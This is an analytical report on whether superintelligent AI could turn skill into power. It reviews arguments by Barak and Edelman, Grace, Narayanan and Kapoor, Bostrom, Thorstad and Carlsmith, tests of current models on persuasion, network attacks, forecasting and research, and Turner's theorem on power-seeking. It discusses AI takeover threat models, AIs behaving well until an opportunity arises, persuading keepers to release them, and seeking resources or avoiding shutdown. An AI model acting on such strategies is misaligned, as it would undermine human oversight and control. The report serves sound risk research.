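Barak and Edelman think that intelligence loses much of its value over long periods. They distinguish between short-term goals, which produce something that people can evaluate on its own, and long-term goals, which nobody can judge with confidence until somebody has pursued them for years. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over the next decade and taking over the world are long-term goals.

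They accept that AI will surpass people at many short-term tasks, including software engineering and hacking. But they argue that long-term plans are different because the world is chaotic, and far enough ahead even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, since everyone does well on very easy questions and effort is wasted on very hard ones.

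Barak and Edelman ask the reader to imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AIs run the other entirely. An AI adviser can say, "Let's sell this product at a loss so that we can increase our market share," and the human can judge whether that makes sense. An AI chief executive might propose a strategy more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only a vast tree of moves and countermoves can explain. The board would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games and doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

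They conclude that people could lose control to AI only if two hypotheses are true. The first, which they grant for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second, which they doubt, is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. The AI would be fighting people who had AIs with short-term goals to write their software, check their security and test their plans, not humanity as it is today.

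They also suggest why long-term planning might be hard for a machine to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the system rarely gets useful feedback. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, it gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about 4 times in 100,000. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which isn't possible for a company that has gone bankrupt.

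That argument, from 2022, concerns how AIs learn. At the time, the most impressive systems had learned mainly by predicting text or images, and Barak and Edelman noted that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. By 2026, according to Patel, AI systems were getting smarter through training on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding. Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well at roughly this kind of task, because programs are fairly easy to test. Even so, a system may not need rewards that take ten years to arrive in order to learn long-term planning. People learn to plan their careers without first trying hundreds of them.

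A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that humans can't match, whereas they would have to rule out every such strategy. Another reader said they had misjudged which jobs require foresight. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anybody knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed it. Good software engineers also plan a program's structure years ahead.

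Another difficulty with Barak and Edelman's argument is that gaining power may not take much foresight. Someone who wants to be rich in thirty years doesn't have to predict what the world will be like then. She can earn money each year and adjust her plans as things change, and the money she has made will be useful whatever happens. An AI that was excellent at short-term tasks could gain influence in the same way, through steps that each made sense on their own. The main protection Barak and Edelman can offer against such an AI is then that people will have equally good short-term AIs of their own.

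### Opponents with AI of their own

Grace makes a similar point about tools. An AI artist in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps not much faster than a human artist in 2022 who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools as good as the AI's abilities, the AI may never have an overwhelming lead.

Grace sees some advantages for an agent with built-in abilities over a human using tools. There might be no equivalent tool if training can't produce the ability without also producing an agent. An agent knows its final goal at every stage of a task, unlike a tool that does one part of it. It is also easier to use your own mind than to reach for a device. A person who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, because nobody takes out a calculator for every item. That advantage disappears when they buy a house, because the calculator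 is then worth the trouble. She therefore expects humans with tools to do worst in fast exchanges and fairly well in large, slow decisions such as planning scientific research.

The history of chess, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote, suggests that people working with AI may not keep an advantage over AI alone. During the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and programs regularly beat programs playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind released AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. A person can still win by doing whatever the program recommends, but then the program is making the decisions and the person has to trust it.

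An AI may also lack people's trust. Grace argues that AIs have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. If the job is important and a betrayal would do a lot of damage, an employer may prefer a slower human with a slightly worse tool. This would keep AIs out of some of the positions from which they could most easily gain power.

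However, the effect depends on how cautious employers are. If the AI is only a little better than a human worker, they may decide not to use it. If it does the work of a hundred people for the price of one, or if a competitor has already hired it, many employers will take the risk. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, mentions that profit and the AI race between the United States and China could overcome obstacles to AI's use. An AI with bad intentions might also behave well until it saw an opportunity, as Karnofsky expects.

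Narayanan and Kapoor base their whole view on this gap between what an AI can do and what people let it do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their essay's claim that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to think about advanced AI, and that it is better to separate capability from power. By "capability" they mean an AI's skill, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning in this report, and by "power" they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. In the future they describe, people and organisations keep most of the control, and more and more jobs consist of supervising AI. Kapoor also said in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

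The later guide in AI as Normal Technology describes this as a long causal chain. Developers improve a model, somebody makes a product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Harm and benefit come when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits to an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it. They think we can control AIs whose goals differ from ours without any scientific breakthrough, and that this doesn't look particularly hard.

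They are right that skill doesn't turn into power automatically. But the words "and should be" matter because an external limit exists only while people maintain it. A bank that requires two employees to approve every large payment has a defence against a clever fraud, but loses it if a busy manager gives the AI both passwords. A socially skilled AI could also influence many of the people who decide whether to keep such limits. Trump's authority comes from institutions, as Patel says, but he had to win elections to get it, and persuading people to grant authority is one way that ability becomes power.

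Companies can already do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Grace rewrites the argument for AI danger with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that most of it still fits. Companies' goals aren't quite the same as humanity's, they seek power, and they have far more resources than a newly built AI would. They cause serious problems, but hardly anyone expects them to destroy the world. So the original argument must depend on some difference between companies and AIs, and Grace thinks its defenders should say what that difference is.

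One plausible difference is that a company consists of people. Its employees have to live in the world it makes, and some of them will refuse an order or call a journalist. An AI whose copies do all its work has no such employees. But until an AI can do without human staff, landlords and suppliers, they limit what it can do, much as employees limit a company.

### How large a handicap?

Grace distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will have an even larger share later. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, her share will grow even when David starts with more of everything else. Grace knows of no good theoretical reason to expect the second, and the dominance reading depends on a very strong version of it.

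Suppose Charlotte has a thousandth of David's wealth, but invests so well that hers grows by 20 per cent a year while his grows by 5 per cent. She overtakes him after about 52 years, or about 11 if her wealth doubles every year. These figures assume that David leaves her alone. If he takes half of what she has every five years, she never catches up at 20 per cent growth. If her wealth doubles every year, she still overtakes him, but after about 13 years. A large enough advantage can therefore overcome both poverty and opposition, but a moderate one may not overcome either.

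The dominance reading is thus too strong for superintelligence in general. A superintelligence on one guarded computer, with owners who distrust it and other AIs watching it, might be unable to do much, even though it outperforms the best human. The reading could still be true of a superintelligence with a big enough lead. The Swedish scores and American salaries can't rule this out, since nobody in those samples was far enough ahead. But they do make it harder to treat the success of clever people as evidence for dominance, because the highest-scoring occupation in the Swedish table is far from the best paid.

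Grace writes that all the world's AIs probably couldn't take over if together they were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. She adds that only the work AIs do towards their own goals counts, and that most of their work might go into tasks people gave them. Between these extremes, the odds of a takeover depend on how many computers the AIs can use, what jobs they have, and how closely people check their work.

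On the good-odds reading, these handicaps matter most when the AI has to act early. An AI with no money, no allies and a week before it is replaced has poor odds, however well it plans. But people are building AI to use it, and each server, account or responsibility they give it removes part of the handicap. An AI that waits could have much better odds later without becoming more intelligent, unless its rivals and the people guarding against it gain even more in the meantime.

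## What do tests of current AI systems show about turning skill into results?

No superintelligence exists to test, but researchers can take systems that already beat most people at some tasks and see how much those systems get done.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If a current AI can persuade strangers in a text chat, a superintelligence presumably could too, at least in the same setting. When a current AI fails at something, a better one might still succeed, so we can learn little about superintelligence from the failure alone. But if an AI is already excellent at one part of a job and the job still doesn't get finished, something else may be holding it up, and the same thing might hold up a superintelligence.

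No test described here measures an AI's chance of taking power. The testers provide things that an AI acting against people's wishes would have to get for itself, such as computers, network access or somebody willing to listen, and in most of the tests nobody tries to stop the AI. Success or failure on these tests is therefore poor evidence of whether an AI could take power.

### Where skill carried over

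Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on 6,923 people in four experiments.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group.

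| Persuader | Number | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, competed under favourable conditions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 43 who came back spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This practice may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

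The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So message for message, the AI was about as good as a top debater, but it could say far more in the time. (The chat software exaggerated the difference somewhat, because humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.)

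The fourth experiment involved real money. An AI and eighteen canvassers competed to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their audience in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what the donors gave when they got a new bonus about four and a half months later.

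The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts by text. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because someone who changes her mind about a policy or gives 21p to children isn't acting against her own interests. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence persuading its keepers to release it. A keeper who knows it is seeking release and has orders to refuse would be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer with no stake in the outcome.

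An AI can attack a computer network without persuading anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models do this on simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to overrun, which the institute estimates would take humans about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

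In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. But a long chain of steps also magnifies small differences in skill. Suppose that an attack fails if any step fails, and that every step is equally hard. A model that gets each step right 96.3 per cent of the time will complete all 32 in about 30 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98.4 per cent of the time will complete them in about 60 per cent. In real attempts a model can often retry a step, but small differences in skill still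 tend to have large effects in any long task. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the institute's six longest single tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, but failed most of its attempts at the full network.

Mythos Preview also got further with more computing power, as the institute let it read and write more text, up to a limit of 100 million tokens (chunks of text). The institute expects that a higher limit would have taken it further still. This result is a small, direct confirmation of the usefulness reading, at least for computing power.

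These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they were small and nobody was defending them. The model also started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The UK AI Security Institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview was able to attack well-defended systems.

Forecasting was the other task on which Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to gain no real lead. The forecasting site Metaculus runs live tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. This matters because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, tests on past events often go wrong when information about the answer leaks into the AI's research.

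In the four tournaments of 2024 and 2025, the bots' average score against the professionals ranged from −20.0 to −8.9, where zero means the teams did equally well. In spring 2026 it was −1.25, on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. The professionals were ahead in both 2026 tournaments, but by too little to rule out chance. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and only four did in the summer.

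Bots have done even better elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants who weren't necessarily the best humans. One man built the winner in less than 150 hours. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, but Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also cites the professionals' large lead over bots at Metaculus, but they had no such lead in the two latest tournaments.

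Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up so far, because the bots have drawn level with the professionals but not pulled ahead. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but only about one point after that. Two tournaments are far too few to tell whether both groups are close to the irreducible error, but if the bots stay level with the professionals for several more years, that will suggest they are.

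These tournaments also leave out conditional questions, which are about what would happen if someone did one thing rather than another. An agent with a goal needs to answer such questions to choose a plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists consulted for the article thought AIs were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

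Still, ordinary forecasts can earn money, which is a resource. One startup's AI had made 6 per cent since June on bets worth $100,000, according to Hindustan Times. A developer at another startup turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was one of the best returns in the betting market's history, so it's a poor guide to what a typical bot would earn. It's also unclear how many of the bets came from his AI.

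### Where less of it carried over

AI is very good at writing code, so software is a natural place to check how much of a skill turns into finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers, across three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

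All three generations together raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by 50 per cent and the number of releases by only 30 per cent. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but people didn't use apps any more than before.

Demirer and colleagues think that human work holds up the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. A standard formula from economics shows what 0.25 means in practice:

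Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, and the equal weights of ½ are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, Y is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI effort raises output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only about 26 per cent. Doubling both would double output.

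The raw figures may exaggerate the loss. Commits vary in size, so 180 per cent more commits needn't mean 180 per cent more software. People also have limited time for apps, so a good new app may take users from an old one. But the lack of growth in usage shows that an AI can't increase the total audience for apps just by helping to write more of them.

Hands-on skill may be the scarce input in a biology laboratory. AI models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and fixing experiments, which has raised fears that they could help beginners do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether help from AI models improves beginners' work in a physical laboratory. The AI made no significant difference on the trial's main measure.

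The AI may still have helped. A trial of 153 people can miss a fairly large effect if few of them succeed. For example, if 8 of 76 people had finished a task without AI and 15 of 77 had finished it with AI, the success rate would have nearly doubled, but the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. The trial does count against the assumption that a model that beats experts on written tests will turn beginners into experts in the lab.

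AI research requires no physical lab work, so an inability to do such work can't be what holds AI agents back there. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

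Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, might have undervalued a different approach. The contrast between the engineering and the research is still interesting because the same agents did both with the same resources.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a computer can check the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model,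 solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

By 29 October, less than two months later, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The 17 aren't directly comparable with the earlier two, because they include every solution by anyone, human or AI, on any budget. Companies also don't always publish their failures. When OpenAI announced ten other proofs in August, it admitted that it had tried further problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it didn't say how many. A list of successes shows that AI can solve hard problems, but to know how often it does, you also need the number of attempts, which a fixed set of problems provides.

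### Feedback, access and consent

The successful cases may have fast feedback in common. A hacker finds out at once whether a password works, and a persuader can read the other person's reply, while a biologist may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

Bots do well at forecasting even though forecasters wait months for their results. Feedback may matter more while people are building an AI than while it is working. A bot's owner can give it only old information, have it forecast events that have since happened, then change its instructions and try again as often as she likes. Human forecasters can't practise this way on events they remember.

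The Erdős problems are a different kind of exception, because Lean checks proofs quickly and reliably, yet GPT-6 Astra still failed at 66 of the 68 problems on the fixed budget. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it will help complete the proof. An agent with a promising idea may therefore get as little useful feedback as one with a hopeless idea until it has a complete proof. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about rewards that arrive only at the end of a long plan.

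Whether an AI can do a task entirely on a computer distinguishes the stronger results from the weaker ones less well than one might expect. All three of the stronger results came from such tasks, but so did the disappointing ones in research and mathematics. Writing the software also required only a computer, and the biology trial was the only test that required anything physical.

The need for other people's consent explains part of the software result, since people can choose not to download an app. It explains very little in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the persuasion experiments, the AI was trying to win consent, and it won more than the experts did.

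Where each test starts and stops may explain the results better. The attacks on simulated networks began after someone had given the model access. The forecasting tournaments ended with a probability that no one had to act on. The persuasion experiments found impressive effects right after the conversation and much weaker ones months later. In the software study, the effect shrank at each stage between writing code and attracting users. If this explanation is right, the results were strong partly because the tests covered only a short part of a longer job. An AI pursuing its own goals would have to complete the whole job, though it might choose a shorter one.

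That pattern mostly fits the cases, but there are only seven, and different researchers chose them for different purposes. Proving a theorem is a partial exception. It is a short job in this sense, with one clear product at the end, but most of the models' attempts failed.

### Lasting bottlenecks or weak models?

The weaker results may be due to a limit outside the AI, such as the slow steps Amodei describes, and better models would run into the same limit. The rival explanation is that the models weren't good enough yet.

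Forecasting tournaments show the risk of settling too quickly on an explanation for an AI's poor results. In mid-2025, bots were losing badly to professional forecasters. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued then that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and suspected that they might be the wrong tool for the job. By August 2026, he thought they were close to the best humans (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). (He has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.) The tournaments had changed little, so a lasting obstacle outside the bots can't have held them back.

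The arithmetic of the 32-step attack shows how a change like this can come suddenly. If a task has many steps and fails when any of them fails, a model can improve for a long time while rarely succeeding, and then start succeeding often after one more modest improvement. An observer who saw only the failures might think the model faced a fundamental obstacle. The research agents of 2026 could be in the same position as that model, but two case studies don't show that they are.

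The case for a lasting bottleneck is strongest in software. The same data show that coding activity rose sharply while releases rose only slightly, which is hard to explain by an inability to code. But the figure of 0.25 describes how people used the tools they had at the time. If programmers spend much of their time checking AI-written code because it often contains mistakes, a more reliable model would free some of that time, and the apparent shortage of people would really be a weakness of the model. A more reliable model wouldn't fix a shortage of users, because better code doesn't give people more time to use software.

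Researchers would need to change one thing at a time to separate the two explanations. They could use a better model while keeping the people, budget and rules the same. If releases then rose in step with coding, the old model was the problem, but if coding rose and releases stayed flat, the bottleneck would look real. They could also keep the same model and add reviewers to see whether more software was released.

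The October proofs don't show how much of the progress in mathematics came from the model and how much from the budget, because the later efforts may have differed from the original test in both. Researchers could measure the model's effect by running a newer model on the problems that are still open, with the same $300 and 72 hours, and the budget's effect by giving GPT-6 Astra ten times the money.

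The biology trial would be more informative with an added group of novices advised by a human expert through the same kind of text chat. If that group did no better than novices without an adviser, better advice from an AI probably wouldn't help much either, and the difficulty would be manual skill. If it did far better than the novices advised by AI, then the mid-2025 models didn't teach well enough.

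## Which steps in the argument from instrumental goals need the assumption?

Tests like these concern what an AI could achieve, but much of the case for AI danger is about what an AI would try to do. That part of the case starts from the idea that some things help with almost any goal.

### Goals that serve other goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People with many different aims fill in tax returns because they would be in trouble if they didn't, not because they have a drive to do it.

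Bostrom lists five things that he expects many intelligent agents to want as means:

- Survival. An agent that still exists next year can work towards its goal next year.
- An unchanged final goal. An agent whose goal changes will start working for something else.
- Better thinking. It leads to better decisions.
- Better technology. It gets more out of the same materials.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly any project.

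He allows for exceptions. An agent that could copy itself might not mind losing one copy, as long as another carried on with the same goal. More intelligence isn't always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

An agent with a modest goal might still want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but if counting had no downside for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would continue. The example requires only that extra resources slightly raise the AI's chance of success, which is the usefulness reading. It doesn't require the AI to be able to defeat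 anybody.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines two claims, which Thorstad (2026) calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization.

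The philosopher Gallow makes almost the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* and explains why the inference fails. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the effort and risk involved, and on what else the agent could be doing.

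You might reply that getting money and technology would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects the downsides to be small is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. That's a fair criticism of a completely abstract argument. But using up time and energy is a downside for any agent whose goal requires them, and greater skill usually saves both.

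Thorstad adds that most agents care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He therefore thinks the case for AI danger needs a third and much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some instrumental goals so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Many people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

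Applied to power, Goal Realization is the usefulness reading. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about values as well as capability. Suppose an AI is certain that it could take over the world. By its own standards, ruling would be worth 100 and continuing to work for people 60. If it doesn't care what happens to people, it takes over. But if it subtracts 50 for their loss of freedom, taking over is worth only 50, so it keeps working for them. So even the dominance reading doesn't establish that an AI would want to take over. The words "if they succeeded" also leave open whether an AI that tried would win.

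### Six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the whole argument in six premises, all about what will be true by 2070. Thorstad quotes them from a 2025 version and adds the names in this table. The last column gives the weakest reading of the achievement premise that each premise requires.

| Premise | What it claims | Reading it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build powerful AI that pursues goals, at a price they can afford | None, if "powerful" means highly skilled |
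| Incentives | They will have strong reasons to build it | None |
| Alignment Difficulty | Such AI will be much harder to build with the right goals than with wrong goals that still leave it attractive to use | Usefulness |
| Power-Seeking | Some of the AIs with wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways | Usefulness for small, cheap gains; good odds for an attempted takeover |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power | Dominance, at least over human opposition |
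| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | None |

The word "powerful" in Possibility can be read in two ways. If it means highly skilled, the premise leaves open what the AI could do to people who resisted it. When Thorstad mentions objections to the premise, he takes it to be about systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. On that reading, Possibility already includes most of what Disempowerment is supposed to add.

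The Incentives and Catastrophe steps don't need the assumption. Incentives is about people's reasons for building AI, and an AI that designed good medicines would be worth building even if it couldn't overpower a small community. Catastrophe is a judgement of value, which some philosophers reject, for example because whatever replaced humanity might be wiser and more numerous.

People who defend Alignment Difficulty often argue that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power wouldn't help. Gallow describes one such goal, bringing you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If an AI with only this goal stopped to gather resources or improve its mind, the milk would arrive later. But people want advanced AI for bigger jobs, so the usefulness reading is plausible for most of the goals they would choose.

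How much Power-Seeking needs depends on what the AI does. It might take extra money or computer access whenever they were cheap and safe to get, whether or not it could ever defeat anyone. An AI that weighs the consequences would attempt an outright takeover only if it thought the odds were good enough. (Strictly, what matters is its own estimate, which could be wrong.)

Disempowerment requires a much stronger assumption, that some AIs could take power and keep it whatever people and other AIs did in response. This is still weaker than the full dominance reading, since an AI could rule the world without being able to cure every disease. But it includes the most disputed part of that reading, that AIs could defeat organised human opposition. A weaker assumption would be enough if people were divided or gave their power away.

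The argument therefore relies heavily on the achievement premise for its claim about what AIs would get, but only a little for its claims about what they would want. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so their probabilities can be multiplied. If, for illustration, each of the five premises other than Disempowerment is 80 per cent likely, their combined probability is about 33 per cent. The total risk is then about 29 per cent if Disempowerment is 90 per cent likely, and about 3 per cent if it is 10 per cent likely.

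### How badly wrong would the goals have to be?

Thorstad's main doubts are about Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, so they would remain even if every superintelligence could achieve any goal it set. He agrees that AIs will probably have somewhat wrong goals, but nobody would need to worry about an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that loss.

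In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. The model, which he says was far from the best, answered no and explained why doing so would be wrong. He concludes that AIs with a good grasp of language are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.

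This weakens Russell's example, which depends on an AI following its instructions too literally, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI cares about. An AI could understand that something is wrong and do it anyway, like the Go machine Häggström described in his reply to Müller and Cannon. What a model writes in a chat is also a poor guide to what it would do with real laboratories.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs train in a wider range of situations, and he points out that nobody has yet seen one near the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. His expectation is reasonable for ordinary work, but developers can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world during training,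 so they wouldn't know for certain how its goals would carry over to that situation.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Because critics found the informal arguments unconvincing, several researchers tried to prove something like instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), uses a Markov decision process, a set of states with the moves an agent can make between them and a reward for being in each state. An optimal agent makes the moves that bring it the most reward over time.

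In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't reverse this choice. Past the entrance to the right-hand room are two spots, and the agent can stay at either or walk back and forth between them. The left-hand room is similar, but the agent can't stay at the upper spot. If the agent shuts down, it stays in a single state forever.

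"Power" has a special meaning here. It is roughly the reward that an agent could get from a position by acting perfectly, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. (A reward function is the rule that says how much each state pays.) The formula is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- γ, which is less than 1, is what a reward is worth compared with the same reward one step earlier.
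- V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. It comes off the total because power concerns the future.
- The fraction at the front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. Shutdown offers one random number, which is 0.5 on average. The right-hand room offers the better of two, which averages about 0.67. The left-hand room averages about 0.58, because the agent can spend only half its time at the upper spot. The right-hand room therefore gives the agent the most power and shutdown gives it the least. The calculation includes no other people or machines, so an agent can have power in this sense without having power over anyone.

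"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning. For any list of rewards, we count how often each move is best across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the states. If we ignore the left-hand room for simplicity, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two spots on the right in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and a spot on the right gets it in the other four, so a patient agent goes right in four of the six.

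Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two moves lead to separate regions, and the possible futures in the larger region include a relabelled copy of those in the smaller one. Then at least as many shuffles favour the move to the larger region as favour the other, however patient the agent is. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so a reward function has to be rather unusual to make an agent choose it.

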